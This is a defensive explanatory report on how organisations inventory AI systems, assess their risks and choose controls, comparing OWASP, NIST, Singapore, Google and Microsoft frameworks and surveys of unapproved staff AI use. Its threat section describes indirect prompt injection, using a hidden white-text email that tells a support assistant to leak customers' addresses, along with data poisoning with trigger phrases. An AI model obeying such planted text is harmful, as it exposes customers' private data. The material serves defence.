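# AI security planning in organisations: frameworks for finding AI systems, assessing their risks and choosing controls

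## What AI security planning protects and which documents guide it

AI security planning is the work an organisation does to find the AI systems it uses or builds, learn how someone could attack them, and decide how to protect them. Most organisations already run a security programme for their ordinary computers and networks, and AI security planning extends that programme to AI systems. Several bodies have published procedures for this work, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency; MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government; OWASP, an open community of software-security practitioners; and the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore.

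### One assistant and its assets

Suppose a company selling kitchen appliances online gives its support team an assistant built on a large language model. The company pays a supplier for access to the model, which runs on the supplier's servers and sends back text. When a customer emails, the assistant reads the message, looks up the order, searches the returns policy and product manuals, and writes a reply. It sends routine replies itself and passes the rest to a member of staff. Because it takes some actions without a person approving each one, it counts as an AI agent.

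An AI asset is anything such a system depends on that someone could attack or that could leak. The assistant has quite a few:

- the customers' emails, which go into the model as input, and the replies that come out
- the system prompt, meaning the standing instructions that the company adds to every request
- the policies, manuals and order records that the assistant retrieves, and the search index over them
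- the assistant's permissions: its account on the order system and its right to send mail in the company's name
- the logs of requests and replies that engineers keep for debugging
- the model itself and its training data, both of which stay with the supplier

OWASP's *AI Security Overview*, the opening part of a free online guide called the AI Exchange, warns that security reviews become difficult when people treat "the AI" as one component. OWASP recommends drawing how data, instructions and actions flow through the system, listing what sits at each step, and naming an owner or supplier for each item. Apostol Vassilev, a NIST researcher, has drawn a general map of this kind for company chatbots. It shows documents, databases and the web as sources of data, and email and calls to other software as actions a chatbot can trigger.

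Four terms describe what can happen to these assets. A threat is a way an attacker or an accident could cause harm through the system. For instance, someone could send the company an ordinary-looking complaint with a line of white text at the bottom that tells the assistant to put the last ten customers' addresses in its reply.

A risk is a threat weighed by how likely it is and how much harm it would do. Anyone can email the company, so attacks are easy to attempt and the company should expect them. The harm depends on what the assistant can access. The risk is serious if its account can open every order on file, but an attacker would gain nothing from the same email if the assistant could read only the public manuals.

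A control is a technical or organisational measure that lowers a risk. The company could set the order system to release only orders that belong to the address the email came from. That check runs outside the model, so no wording in an email can switch it off. Having a supervisor read a sample of sent replies each week is also a control, though a weaker one.

Residual risk is the risk that remains once controls are in place. For example, someone who forges a customer's address could still access that one customer's orders. Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE-AI*, a MITRE report on securing systems that contain AI, write that organisations must accept such risk, transfer it, ignore it or manage it by other means, such as insurance. OWASP lists mitigating, transferring, avoiding and accepting as ways to treat a risk, and its procedure ends with the organisation accepting what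 remains for each threat. Requiring acceptance is better than allowing organisations to ignore a risk, because a person has to make the decision.

### Attacks that exist because there is a model

Prompt injection, the attack in the white-text example, uses text to make a language model follow an attacker's instructions. It is called direct when the user types the text and indirect when the text arrives inside a document, web page or email that the system feeds to the model. It works because the model receives the company's instructions and the customer's words together as text, and nothing reliably marks which are instructions to follow and which are material to work on. Suppliers train models to resist it and sell filters against it, but OWASP advises assuming that some injections will get through and limiting the damage they can do.

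Evasion also misleads a model through its input, but with crafted data instead of instructions. For example, a spammer might add certain words to a message so that a spam filter lets it through. The assistant makes one similar decision when it separates routine emails from those that staff should see, and a customer could word an awkward request so that it passes as routine. Evasion would be a greater risk to the company if it added a model to flag fraudulent refund claims, because anyone who fooled that model would get money from the company.

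An attacker can tamper with the examples a model learns from (data poisoning) or with the model itself (model poisoning). Either way, the model later behaves as the attacker wants, perhaps only when a particular phrase appears. Vassilev reports that an attacker can cause failures by poisoning about 0.001% of the data, or one item in 100,000. That amount is easy to reach when suppliers train models on the public web, where anyone can publish. The company can do little about its supplier's training data, but it controls the documents that the assistant retrieves. An attacker who could edit the returns policy in the index would get a similar result with far less effort.

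Training data extraction means querying a model to obtain information about the data it was trained on. Sometimes the model repeats a passage from that data. Subtler attacks are statistical, such as membership inference, which reveals whether a particular person's record was in the training set. OWASP gives the example of a model trained on criminal histories, where being in the set is itself damaging. OWASP rates statistical attacks as low to zero risk for generative models. It takes repetition more seriously because these models are trained on enormous collections of text and have no built-in controls on who may see what.

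An attacker can steal a model by copying its file, or by sending it many queries and training an imitation on the answers. The owner loses intellectual property, and the attacker can test prompt injections or evasions on the copy without anyone noticing.

Published lists group these attacks differently but agree on most of them. NIST's catalogue, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), divides attacks on predictive AI (models that classify or forecast) into evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks, with the extraction of training data counted under privacy. For generative AI, according to an OECD summary, NIST adds supply-chain attacks, direct and indirect prompt injection, misuse, and the security of agents. Much of the attention has since shifted to agents. NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition on 9 November, with a separate index of attacks on agents, and set 18 December as the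 deadline for comments.

Most other threats to the assistant are ordinary IT threats, such as a clerk reusing a stolen password, an unpatched mail server or an order database left open to the internet. Some old threats have new targets. For example, a thief might copy the debugging logs, which contain thousands of customer emails. OWASP treats AI security as the sum of threats to AI assets and threats to everything else, and leaves the second part to existing guides. It adds that most of the controls an organisation needs will be familiar, unless it trains its own models. The appliance company's existing security staff can therefore do most of the work.

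### Who runs the model

How much a company has to secure depends on where its model comes from. OWASP describes three delivery models, and the company's security duties increase from one to the next.

The company uses a hosted model, so the supplier looks after the model and the servers it runs on. The company still has to secure its own application, prompts, retrieved data, accounts and permissions, output handling and monitoring. The supplier also receives the emails of the company's customers in readable form, because the model cannot process them otherwise. OWASP points out that hosted office software works the same way, and that the supplier may guard its servers better than the company would.

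If the company instead downloads an openly published model and runs it on its own machines, the emails stay in-house. The company then becomes responsible for choosing the model, checking that the files are genuine, hardening, isolating and patching the servers, and having enough capacity. It also has to do without the very largest models, which are typically available only from their makers. Kressel and colleagues argue that most organisations that acquire a model have little or no means of determining the risks of running it, because vendors do not describe well what went into its training.

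The third arrangement is to train or adapt a model. The company might fine-tune its model (train it further) on five years of old support emails so that the replies sound like its own staff. It must then also secure the training data, the training pipeline, the evaluation, the resulting model files and the decision to release them. Kressel and colleagues point out that if a model runs on the company's own machines and does not change when it handles sensitive text, it cannot leak that text later as a result. They add that once sensitive text has changed the model, the organisation must treat the model itself as sensitive, because someone may be able to extract the text. The fine-tuned model therefore needs the same protection as the mailbox that supplied its training data. If the company fine-tunes a hosted model, it shares these security duties with the supplier.

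Real products often mix all three. OWASP gives the example of a product that sends each request through a hosted general-purpose model, a classifier on the organisation's own servers and a fine-tuned model for search. OWASP advises recording who is responsible for each component, since one label for the whole product would be wrong for some components.

### Kinds of document

Someone at the company who goes looking for guidance will find a great many publications with similar titles and quite different uses.

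| Kind | What it offers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Process framework | A procedure: what to do, in what order | GUARD, in OWASP's AI Exchange |
| Threat catalogue | Known ways of attacking AI systems | MITRE ATLAS |
| Control catalogue | A numbered list of controls to select from | NIST SP 800-53 |
| Certifiable management standard | Requirements that an outside auditor can certify an organisation against | ISO/IEC 27001, on information security |
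| Law | Duties that an authority can enforce | The EU AI Act |

Taking one kind for another wastes a lot of effort. MITRE compiles ATLAS from real attacks and from demonstrations by security researchers, which makes it a good source of ideas about what might happen to the assistant. It contains no order of work, and working through every entry would be a poor plan for a company that trains no models. SP 800-53 is a catalogue for information systems of all sorts, and the company would need some way of picking from it. Certification carries a different trap. OWASP describes ISO/IEC 27001 as focused on controls, whereas the EU AI Act looks more to outcomes, so a certified organisation may still lack evidence that it has reduced its risks enough. (ISO/IEC 42001 is the corresponding management standard for AI.)

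Many publications belong to more than one kind. The AI Exchange contains long lists of threats and controls besides its procedure. In *SAFE-AI*, Kressel and colleagues match attack techniques from ATLAS with controls from SP 800-53, because NIST had not revised that catalogue for AI when they wrote in April 2025.

NIST has since begun to fill that gap with control overlays, which are ready-made selections and adaptations of catalogue controls for one kind of system. Its page *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five proposed use cases, one of them an assistant built on a language model. The title follows an executive order of 29 September 2026 that requires US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where they used to write "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The order's definition, quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, covers the same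 technologies as the older term in US statute. NIST renamed the overlay project in October but left its earlier documents unchanged, so both abbreviations are now in use for the same subject.

### The cycle behind the process frameworks

Process frameworks for AI grew out of a cycle that security staff have long used for ordinary systems. NIST (2016) sets out one version, the Risk Management Framework, as seven steps for any type of technology and any size of organisation. US federal departments generally follow it. (NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is a separate and broader document, despite the name.)

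To apply the cycle to the assistant, the company would first prepare, which includes deciding who manages security and privacy risks. It would then categorise the system by how bad it would be if the customers' emails leaked, if someone altered them, or if the service stopped. Next, it would select controls from SP 800-53 based on a risk assessment, implement them and document how it did so. It would assess whether the controls are in place, work as intended and produce the desired result. A senior person would then decide whether to authorise the system to operate, taking on the residual risk if they do. The company would monitor the controls and the risks for as long as the assistant runs.

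Kressel and colleagues think AI changes only the prepare, select and assess steps and leaves the other four largely unaffected. For the prepare step, they recommend that organisations bring in AI specialists and reconsider how much risk they tolerate. Their view of the other four seems right for categorising but doubtful for monitoring. OWASP points out that a new model version, a reworded prompt or a new document source can invalidate earlier test results. A company that uses a hosted model may not control when the model changes. Monitoring an assistant therefore has to include detecting these changes and retesting, which is more than most monitoring of ordinary software involves.

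### Two neighbouring subjects

Security planning for AI leaves out most questions of whether a system is fair or accurate. Kressel and colleagues put fairness, equity, explainability and reliability outside their scope. OWASP separates security from how well a model performs and how evenly it treats different groups when nobody is attacking it. Suppose the assistant tells a customer that she has sixty days to return a kettle, but the policy gives her thirty. This is an accuracy problem if the model made a mistake and a security problem if somebody edited the policy in the index. The company may not know at first which it is dealing with.

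Accidents blur the line further. If the assistant sends one customer's order history to another, there is no attacker, but private information has still reached the wrong person, and most security teams would want to know. Kressel and colleagues include accidental threats among those a defence should address. NIST has faced the same difficulty in planning its incident-response guidance. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the agency is considering one part for cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and possibly another for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

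The other related subject is attackers' use of AI. A criminal may have a language model write a convincing fake invoice and send it to the company's accountant. The company would face that attack even if it used no AI itself, and the defences are payment checks and staff training. NIST's preliminary draft Cyber AI Profile has separate focus areas for securing AI systems, using AI in defence and thwarting attacks that use AI. It draws the three as overlapping circles, and an attack can fall under more than one of them. For example, a criminal could have the model write ten thousand variants of the white-text email and send them all to the assistant.

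## The order of steps in the main process frameworks

The published process frameworks cover much the same work of finding AI systems, assessing their risks, choosing controls and checking that the controls work. They differ in where the work starts, what an organisation must already have, and whether they are written for a whole organisation or for the person who runs one system. The appliance company would spend its first month quite differently depending on which framework it followed.

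### OWASP's five steps

In its AI Exchange, OWASP sets out five steps for an organisation, and their initials spell GUARD.

Govern comes first and covers AI management in general, including security. The organisation finds out where it uses AI, decides who is responsible for what, sets policies, assesses the impact of its systems, checks which laws apply and trains its staff. Suppose the appliance company gives this job to its head of operations. She finds the support assistant, a tool that drafts product descriptions for the website, and the finance team's plan to have a model flag suspicious refund claims. She records all three with an owner for each.

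The Understand step works from that list. OWASP includes ideas for using AI as well as systems already in use, so the refund model belongs on the list. For each entry, the company uses a decision tree to identify the threats that apply, then makes sure its engineers and security staff understand them. It also separates the controls it has to run itself from those that fall to a supplier. It adds the supplier's controls to its purchasing process, for instance by asking the model supplier how long it stores customers' emails.

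In the Adapt step, the company extends its existing security programme to AI. Threat modelling (a structured review of how someone could attack a system) now covers AI and involves engineers from every team. Testing includes attacks on models, and supplier checks also cover data, models and hosting. In this step, OWASP also asks for a written record of the risk assessment, the controls chosen, the reasons for choosing them and the evidence that they lowered the risk. The EU AI Act requires such a record for some systems. For other systems, the record is still useful when the engineer who chose the controls leaves.

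The Reduce step limits the damage when something goes wrong anyway. The company keeps less of its sensitive data, or disguises it, and uses permissions, filters and human oversight to restrict what the model can do. It might delete the debugging logs after two weeks and remove phone numbers from emails before the model reads them. OWASP's reason for this step is that a model can always be wrong or manipulated.

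In the Demonstrate step, the company proves to managers, regulators and clients that its safeguards do what it claims. It does this with test results, documentation and plain explanations of how the system works.

The five steps take very different amounts of time. Govern could take a large firm a year, while an engineer could narrow the assistant's access to orders in a few days. A company that strictly followed the letters in sequence would make the mistake of leaving its assistant able to open every order until it had finished rewriting its security practices. It makes more sense to do Reduce at once for any system already in use, and again later with better information.

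OWASP also waits until after the fifth step to give some of its best advice, which is to consider whether the problem needs AI at all, since removing an unnecessary AI component removes every AI-related risk that came with it. The finance team should consider this before it builds the refund model. A few fixed rules, such as flagging a third refund claim in a month, might be enough, and customers can't get around them with persuasive wording. The question fits best in Understand, where the list already includes ideas that nobody has built yet.

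GUARD includes assigning responsibilities, but it doesn't name a role for each step or set a date for repeating the process. OWASP has a group working on formal processes for assessing risk and assigning responsibility. A late August 2026 copy of its roadmap also listed a fuller step-by-step guide among the work OWASP had hoped to deliver before the summer.

### Singapore's four steps

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Guidelines and Companion Guide on Securing AI Systems* (2024) are for system owners, the people responsible for a particular AI system. The owner takes four steps: assess the security risks, prioritise them, select and implement measures, and evaluate the residual risk.

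At the appliance company, the head of customer support owns the assistant. She ranks hidden instructions in customers' emails as the most serious threat, because the assistant's account can open every order, and a leak of the debugging logs as the second. She has one engineer for three weeks. He restricts order lookups to the sender's own orders and shortens the time the company keeps its logs. She leaves better email filtering for the next quarter. Then she considers the remaining risk from forged sender addresses, and either accepts it in writing or has customers log in before the assistant discusses an order.

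Prioritising as a separate step is sensible because it makes the owner accept that she can't do everything. But it comes at an awkward point, because she ranks the risks before she knows how much time and money it would take to treat them. A moderate risk that an engineer can remove in an hour should be treated before a larger one that needs a new system, so in practice she will have to revisit the ranking once the engineer has given his estimates.

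Owners largely choose their own measures. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore describes the Companion Guide as "not prescriptive". The guide collects controls and good practice from industry and academia, and refers to MITRE ATLAS and OWASP's lists of the top ten risks. The agency intends to keep updating both documents and has since drafted an addendum on agents.

### NIST's comparison of a current and a target state

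NIST takes a different approach in its draft Cyber AI Profile. A NIST profile describes an organisation's security in terms of the outcomes in the Cybersecurity Framework, a general guide that NIST last revised in 2024. The framework has six functions (Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover), which divide into 22 categories and then into 106 specific outcomes. One outcome is that the organisation manages access permissions and gives each account only the access it needs.

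The organisation writes a Current Profile, which records how far it achieves each outcome now, and a Target Profile, which records what it wants to achieve. The Cybersecurity Framework sets out five steps for this: decide what the profile covers, gather information, write the profile, analyse the gaps between current and target and plan how to close them, and then carry out the plan and update the profile. At the appliance company, the assistant can currently read every order, and the target for access permissions is that it can read only the sender's orders. The plan names the engineer who will change the order system and his deadline.

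The draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) adds considerations and proposed priorities for AI to these outcomes in three overlapping focus areas, called Secure, Defend and Thwart. An organisation can take one area at a time, change the proposed priorities, or begin with only the outcomes marked as high priority.

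The appliance company could reasonably start with Secure because it has an AI assistant, and skip Defend unless its security team uses AI. It should not delay Thwart for long, since it can train its accountant to spot fake invoices without an AI inventory.

Because of this flexibility, an organisation gets a list of outcomes and a method for finding gaps, but must work out the measures from other sources, such as the control overlays that NIST is also drafting. The priorities are also proposals, which Megas and colleagues drew from published literature, specialists and public working sessions. They reflect informed opinion about organisations in general, so a particular organisation may have good reasons to set different priorities.

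Writing the profiles is slow, and NIST has suggested using AI to draft them. In August 2026 it released a draft guide with sample prompts for producing a current-state profile from a company's documents and interview notes, and a target-state profile from its documents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Drafts Guide for Using AI in Cyber Framework Assessments*. The guide tells organisations to have qualified staff review the results, and to check a tool's data retention and training settings before submitting anything sensitive. This check matters because a list of every gap in a company's defences is among the most useful documents an attacker could get from it.

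The Cyber AI Profile is not yet final. The December 2025 text is an initial preliminary draft, which precedes the initial public draft. Comments closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST held a workshop that month. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists governance challenges, the need for consistent terms, and how stable the profile would be over time among the workshop's main themes. Three online working sessions followed in April and May, the last on usability.

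NIST had planned to release the initial public draft in 2026. In mid-November the project page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments" and offered only the preliminary draft. An organisation that wants to start now can safely build on the Cybersecurity Framework's outcomes, which are final, but should expect the AI considerations and priorities to change.

The page's title uses "SI" because of the September executive order on terminology, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order (full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*) does not require agencies to change documents they have already issued, so the draft is still called the Cyber AI Profile.

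### Two companies' sequences

Google published its Secure AI Framework in 2023, along with a short four-step guide to putting it into practice. The organisation works out what business problem the AI will solve and what data it needs, assembles a team from across the business, teaches the team the basics of AI, and then applies the framework's six elements.

Those elements are broad, and include extending existing security to AI systems, bringing AI into attack detection and response, automating defences, making controls consistent across platforms, adjusting controls through testing and feedback, and considering each system's risks within the business process around it. The grounding in AI is unusual and useful, because the company's lawyer, support manager and security engineer will probably have different ideas of what a system prompt is when they first discuss the assistant. Google sells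 AI models, cloud services and security products, so it has an interest in customers feeling able to go ahead with AI.

Microsoft's online guidance on security for AI has four stages: prepare, discover, protect and govern. Preparing means setting up protection for accounts, devices and data. Discovering means finding the AI applications that staff use and the sensitive data they put into them. Protecting means applying controls to those applications and data, and governing means meeting legal and regulatory requirements, for example by keeping records of how staff use AI.

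Microsoft sells products for each stage, including Entra for managing accounts and access, Purview for protecting data and Defender for detecting attacks. Its guidance mostly explains which product to use when. This makes it concrete, and a company that already pays for these products may get a first list of AI applications faster from them than from a questionnaire. The guidance is less helpful for decisions that no product covers, such as whether the assistant should send replies on its own.

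### Where the same work falls

Where a framework doesn't specify a document for a step, the table gives the one an organisation would need to finish that step.

| | OWASP's GUARD | Singapore's guidelines | NIST's Cyber AI Profile | Google's Secure AI Framework | Microsoft's guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery of AI | Step 1, Govern | None; the owner already has a system | Identify function | Within step 4 | Stage 2, Discover |
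| Risk assessment | Step 2, Understand | Steps 1 and 2 | While setting the target state | Within step 4 | No separate stage |
| Control selection | Steps 2 to 4 | Step 3 | In the action plan | Within step 4 | Stages 1 and 3 |
| Review | Step 5, Demonstrate | Step 4 | When updating the profiles | Within step 4 | Stage 4, Govern, for compliance |
| Who is responsible | Whoever the organisation names in step 1 | System owner | Security programme, with priorities from leadership | Team from across the business | IT, security and compliance staff |
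| Documents | List of AI uses (step 1); threats for each use (step 2); risk and control record (step 3); evidence file (step 5) | Risk assessment (1); ranked list (2); record of measures (3); signed acceptance (4) | Current Profile, Target Profile, action plan | Statement of use (1); team list (2); model inventory and risk profiles (4) | Access and data settings (1); report on AI use (2); control settings (3); compliance records (4) |

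Only GUARD and Microsoft's guidance make discovery a distinct step near the start. Singapore's four steps begin once somebody has a system to assess. They work well for the assistant, which has an owner and a budget, but they miss a chatbot that a warehouse manager uses to translate suppliers' contracts, because nobody at the warehouse thinks of himself as a system owner.

Google's guide places the model inventory under the last of its six elements, after the organisation has studied its intended use of AI, formed a team and extended its defences. That order suits a company planning its first AI project, but a company whose staff have used AI tools for three years needs the inventory much sooner.

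The Cyber AI Profile is harder to place. Megas and colleagues assume that an organisation already has a cybersecurity programme, and the Cybersecurity Framework's Identify function includes keeping inventories of systems, software, services and data. So a company with a good programme has a list to start from. That list probably includes the email system and the order database, but it may well not show that the email supplier added an AI summary feature last spring.

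### One organisation or one system's life

The differences in the table come partly from who each procedure is for. GUARD is for an organisation that may have dozens of AI systems, and a manager could apply it to all of them once a year. Other documents cover a single system from its first design to its removal.

In addition to their four steps, Singapore's guidelines group their advice under five stages: planning and design, development, deployment, operations and maintenance, and end of life. The UK government's voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, published in January 2025, divides its thirteen principles among almost the same five stages.

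The code also sets separate duties for developers, who create or adapt an AI system, and system operators, who put it into use. The appliance company would hold both roles, since it built the assistant around a supplier's model and runs it. If its staff assumed that "developer" meant only the model supplier, they would miss the company's own duties as a developer.

In the planning stage, a company building an assistant to answer customer messages decides whether it may send replies on its own, while that decision is still easy to change. In deployment, the company sets up a way to handle incidents before the first customer writes in. In operation, it monitors the assistant's inputs and outputs.

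The end-of-life stage covers retiring a system, which GUARD's five steps leave out. If the company replaces the assistant next year, somebody has to delete the search index and the logs, close the assistant's account on the order system and ask the supplier to delete the data it holds. If the account stayed open, an attacker who gained control of it could read orders and send email in the company's name.

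The drawback is that organisations rarely start at the first stage. Both the UK code and Singapore's guidelines place the assessment of threats in the design stage and the tracking of assets in development. This order suits a new system, whose assets don't exist yet. But if an assistant has been answering emails for a year, the company should list the assets first, because the threats depend on what the assistant can now reach, which may be more than when it was designed. A company that buys a finished product joins even later, and its development stage consists only of choosing a supplier and asking good questions.

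OWASP's AI Exchange offers a way to join the two views. Besides GUARD, it has a table of six engineering activities for a single product, from framing the task to operating and changing the system, with a security question for each. When the company connects the assistant to its order system, the question is what the model can read, disclose, modify or trigger, and with whose permissions. When it later changes the assistant, the question is whether staff can detect and contain failures. A company of any size needs one procedure to find its systems and assign their owners, and another for each owner to follow.

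### Governance first or discovery first

Security managers starting this work often have to choose whether to first set up governance (responsibilities, policies, perhaps a committee) or find out what AI the organisation has.

One reason to start with governance is that finding AI systems takes authority. The head of operations can't get a straight answer from the sales director about the sales team's tools unless someone senior has told the director to give one. The list of systems will also be out of date within months if nobody is responsible for it.

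The company also has to decide what counts as an AI system. Megas and colleagues deliberately leave "AI" undefined, but their examples include search engines, scheduling software and recommendation systems. Going by those examples, the list should include the search box in the company's online shop and its "customers also bought" panel, as well as the assistant. A narrower reading would leave them off. Either approach could be right for this company, but if two people use different ones, their lists can't be combined.

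The argument for starting with discovery is that rules written without facts tend to address the wrong problem. The company might spend three months on a careful policy for its support assistant while the warehouse manager pastes contracts into a free chatbot every day. If it instead begins by banning all unapproved tools, he has a reason to hide which ones he uses, and the inventory will be wrong from the start. Discovery also gives a committee specific cases to discuss. Managers usually can't say how much AI risk they will tolerate in the abstract, but they find it much easier to decide whether they mind a supplier's contract ending up on another company's server.

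These frameworks conflict less than their headings suggest, partly because they use "Govern" to mean different things. OWASP's GUARD starts with Govern, but the first item within it is knowing where the organisation uses AI, so discovery comes almost first too. Microsoft puts Govern last, but uses the word to mean compliance. In NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, Govern covers strategy, roles, policy and oversight. NIST draws it at the centre of a wheel and tells organisations to work on all the functions concurrently.

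An organisation probably needs very little governance before it starts listing its AI systems. It needs one person with the authority to ask about them, a rough definition of what to include, and a promise that nobody will get into trouble for disclosing a tool. It can then draw up the first list and use it to write detailed policies. This is a judgement based on how the steps depend on one another. Neither GUARD nor the Cyber AI Profile compares organisations that tried different orders.

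Buying tools before doing either is the order most likely to waste money. Suppose the appliance company buys a filter that detects prompt injection and installs it in front of the support assistant, because that is the AI system everyone knows about. The filter doesn't cover the warehouse manager's chatbot, and its alerts pile up in a shared mailbox because nobody has decided who reads them. The assistant can still open every order on file, so an email that gets past the filter does as much harm as it would have without one.

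The purchase may even make things worse if the managers now believe they have dealt with the problem. OWASP cautions that security measures for AI often can't meet the standard people expect from other software.

Two kinds of early spending are easier to justify. A tool that finds AI applications in network traffic can be a reasonable first purchase for a firm too large to survey by hand, provided somebody is ready to follow up on what it finds. The other is fixing an obvious problem in a system already in use. If a company knows that its assistant can read every customer's order, for example, an engineer can fix that without a committee or an inventory and document the fix afterwards.

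## Finding and recording the AI an organisation uses

The appliance company's head of operations has three entries on her list of AI so far, but the company almost certainly uses more. She needs to look for four kinds of AI, and the company's IT registers are a poor guide to all of them.

Stand-alone tools include chatbots, translators and services that transcribe meetings. Staff can open one in a browser and start using it within a minute. Nobody buys or installs anything, so the tool does not appear in purchasing records or the list of installed software.

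Other AI arrives in updates to software the company already has, as the email supplier's summary feature did, and the register doesn't change. Sometimes the buyer doesn't know that a service uses AI. The US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), has a contract with ID.me to verify taxpayers' identities. IRS officials did not know that the service used AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reports that some agencies awarded contracts because they wanted AI, while in other cases suppliers introduced it.

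Programmers also put models into the company's own software. It takes only a few lines of code to send text to a model supplier and use the answer. The register may list the stock-forecasting program without recording that a model now does the forecasting.

Agents need credentials to get into other systems, so an organisation can find agents by looking for the accounts, passwords and keys they use. A key is a long secret code that lets one program use another. The support assistant has its own account on the order system, but the account looks like any other in a list of several hundred. An agent that an employee set up with her own password would be harder to spot, because the order system would record everything it did as her work.

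IT registers list items such as laptops, licences and accounts, not what people do with them, so one entry can cover several uses of AI. If marketing uses a chatbot to write slogans and the personnel department uses the same one to summarise sick notes, the licence register has one entry for two uses with very different risks.

### How much AI staff use without approval

Shadow AI means AI tools that staff use without the organisation's approval or knowledge. Published estimates of how many workers use it range from about a fifth to more than two-thirds, mostly because the surveys asked different questions.

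Deloitte, a consultancy that advises companies on AI, surveyed 25,000 UK workers. ITPro's *Workers are so keen on using AI at work* reports that 63% had used generative AI for work and 31% used it without their employer's knowledge. According to TechRadar's *I’ve just done about 2 weeks' work in an hour*, the 31% is a share of those who use generative AI, which is about 20% of all the workers surveyed.

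Microsoft reported a much higher figure in late 2025. According to ITPro's *You cannot manage what you do not know*, it found that 71% of UK employees had used unapproved consumer AI tools at work, and more than half said they did so every week. The two results are compatible because a manager may know that her team uses an unapproved chatbot, and those workers would be counted in Microsoft's figure but not in Deloitte's.

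Two-thirds of office workers secretly use banned AI tools, according to a survey by PagerDuty, which sells software for handling IT incidents (Udinmwen, 2026, *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly*). The data workers said they had shared with public AI systems included customer information (34%) and sensitive business information such as financial data (31%).

Zapier, which sells software that links applications and automates tasks, surveyed 1,005 US workers at companies with at least 500 employees. Boston 25 News' *79% of workers have entered sensitive info like logins into AI* reports that half had ignored their workplace's AI restrictions and 31% had entered login details or keys into an AI tool. Some of the 31% may only have pasted in code that happened to contain a key, but anyone who gives an agent a working login creates access that isn't recorded in any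 register.

All four sponsors sell products or advice that companies are more likely to buy if they worry about how staff use AI. Deloitte's figure deserves the most weight, because Deloitte surveyed a large sample and asked whether the employer knew, which is what matters for an inventory. The figure may still be too low, since people who hide a tool from their employer may also hide it in a survey. These percentages may not hold for any given company, but a company whose list contains no shadow AI should assume the list is incomplete.

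The reasons staff give for using unapproved AI are useful for planning a search. In Zapier's survey, 53% of those who used personal AI accounts for work preferred their own tools, and 39% found it too slow or difficult to get one from their employer. TechRadar's *What employee adoption of Shadow AI is telling the enterprise* reports that in Microsoft's research, more than a quarter said their employer offered no approved alternative. *Shadow IT*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), similarly attributes most unapproved technology to staff trying to do their jobs with inadequate equipment, rather than to deliberate rule-breaking.

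In September 2026 the NCSC warned that shadow AI was likely to persist because staff adopt services faster than organisations can assess them and offer alternatives, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*. Organisations therefore have to account for new tools that arrive while they are searching for AI already in use.

### Five ways to look

The cheapest method is to ask staff. A short questionnaire, or a manager visiting each department, can uncover tools on personal phones that no company system records. Asking also reveals what people use a tool for, which invoices rarely show. It misses AI that staff don't recognise as AI, such as the "customers also bought" panel, and tools they would rather not mention. In Deloitte's survey, 23% thought there was a stigma attached to using AI, and 64% worried that managers would conclude AI could do their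 jobs. The Australian government's guidance page *Manage unapproved AI use* adds that people may see using AI as cheating or fear looking lazy.

Asking employees which AI tools they use does little damage to trust if the company keeps its promise not to punish anyone. An anonymous questionnaire should give a more accurate total, but it can't identify each tool's owner. The company could first ask everyone anonymously how many tools they use, then invite them to register those tools under their own names in return for quick approval or a better alternative.

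Purchase records, such as contracts, company card statements and expense claims, help identify paid tools and usually the person who ordered each one. That person is the obvious candidate to be the tool's owner. The records leave out free tools, which 46% of the workers in Deloitte's survey said they used, and tools that staff pay for themselves, which 17% said they used. Searching the records doesn't bother staff much unless the company uses their expense claims to catch them out.

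AI can be hard to find in existing contracts. IRS procurement officials told GAO that a keyword search could miss it because contracts describe the result the agency wants rather than the technology that produces it. But an official who had tried such a search thought it was feasible. The IRS had searched using terms from government guidance but hadn't asked its AI governance team for better ones. It also had contract software, listed in its own AI inventory, that could use AI to search the full text. As of May 2025, the procurement office had no plans to review existing contracts, and thousands of documents remained unexamined.

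Sign-in logs list the outside services that staff open with their work accounts, and network logs list the sites that company devices connect to. Together they reveal free tools and how often people use them. They are much less useful for finding AI inside approved software, because a summary feature in the email program connects to the same supplier as the email itself. They also miss personal phones on mobile networks. In Zapier's survey, 26% said their organisation restricted or blocked certain AI tools but they had used a personal device or account to reach them anyway. If a company blocks chatbots before it reads its logs, it may therefore record a fall in use when staff have only moved to other devices.

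Using logs damages trust the most, because staff may feel that the company is watching them. The head of operations can limit the damage by telling staff beforehand what she will collect and why. She should count services and users without reading what people typed. Reading it would teach her more about the data at risk, but she can learn most of that by asking the users of the five busiest services.

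Scans of code and cloud accounts are the main way to find models in code and the credentials of agents. A scanner can search code for software libraries that load models, calls to model suppliers, and keys left in the code. In a cloud account (computing rented from a supplier such as Amazon or Microsoft), it can list the models running there and the accounts that programs use. A scan won't find a script on an employee's laptop or an agent that runs entirely on an outside service. Developers tend to mind scans less than other staff mind logs, since many already use tools that check their code. But a scanner that can read everything is an attractive target for attackers, so the inventory should include it if it uses AI.

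Turning the results into a list with owners is harder. *AI Native Asset Intelligence* (Engelberg, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) describes how the security company Sola Security approaches this for IT assets in general. Its software collects settings, identities and activity records from cloud accounts, sign-in systems and code-hosting sites, then links them through shared details such as email addresses and code owners. The same method could connect an AI model on a rented server to the developer who put it there. The snapshot used to test the software held 131,625 resources of 178 types. The test measured how well the software ranked those resources but not how many it had missed, so the study gives an idea of the scale of the task but no evidence that the list was complete. A large organisation would need to filter such a list to make it readable.

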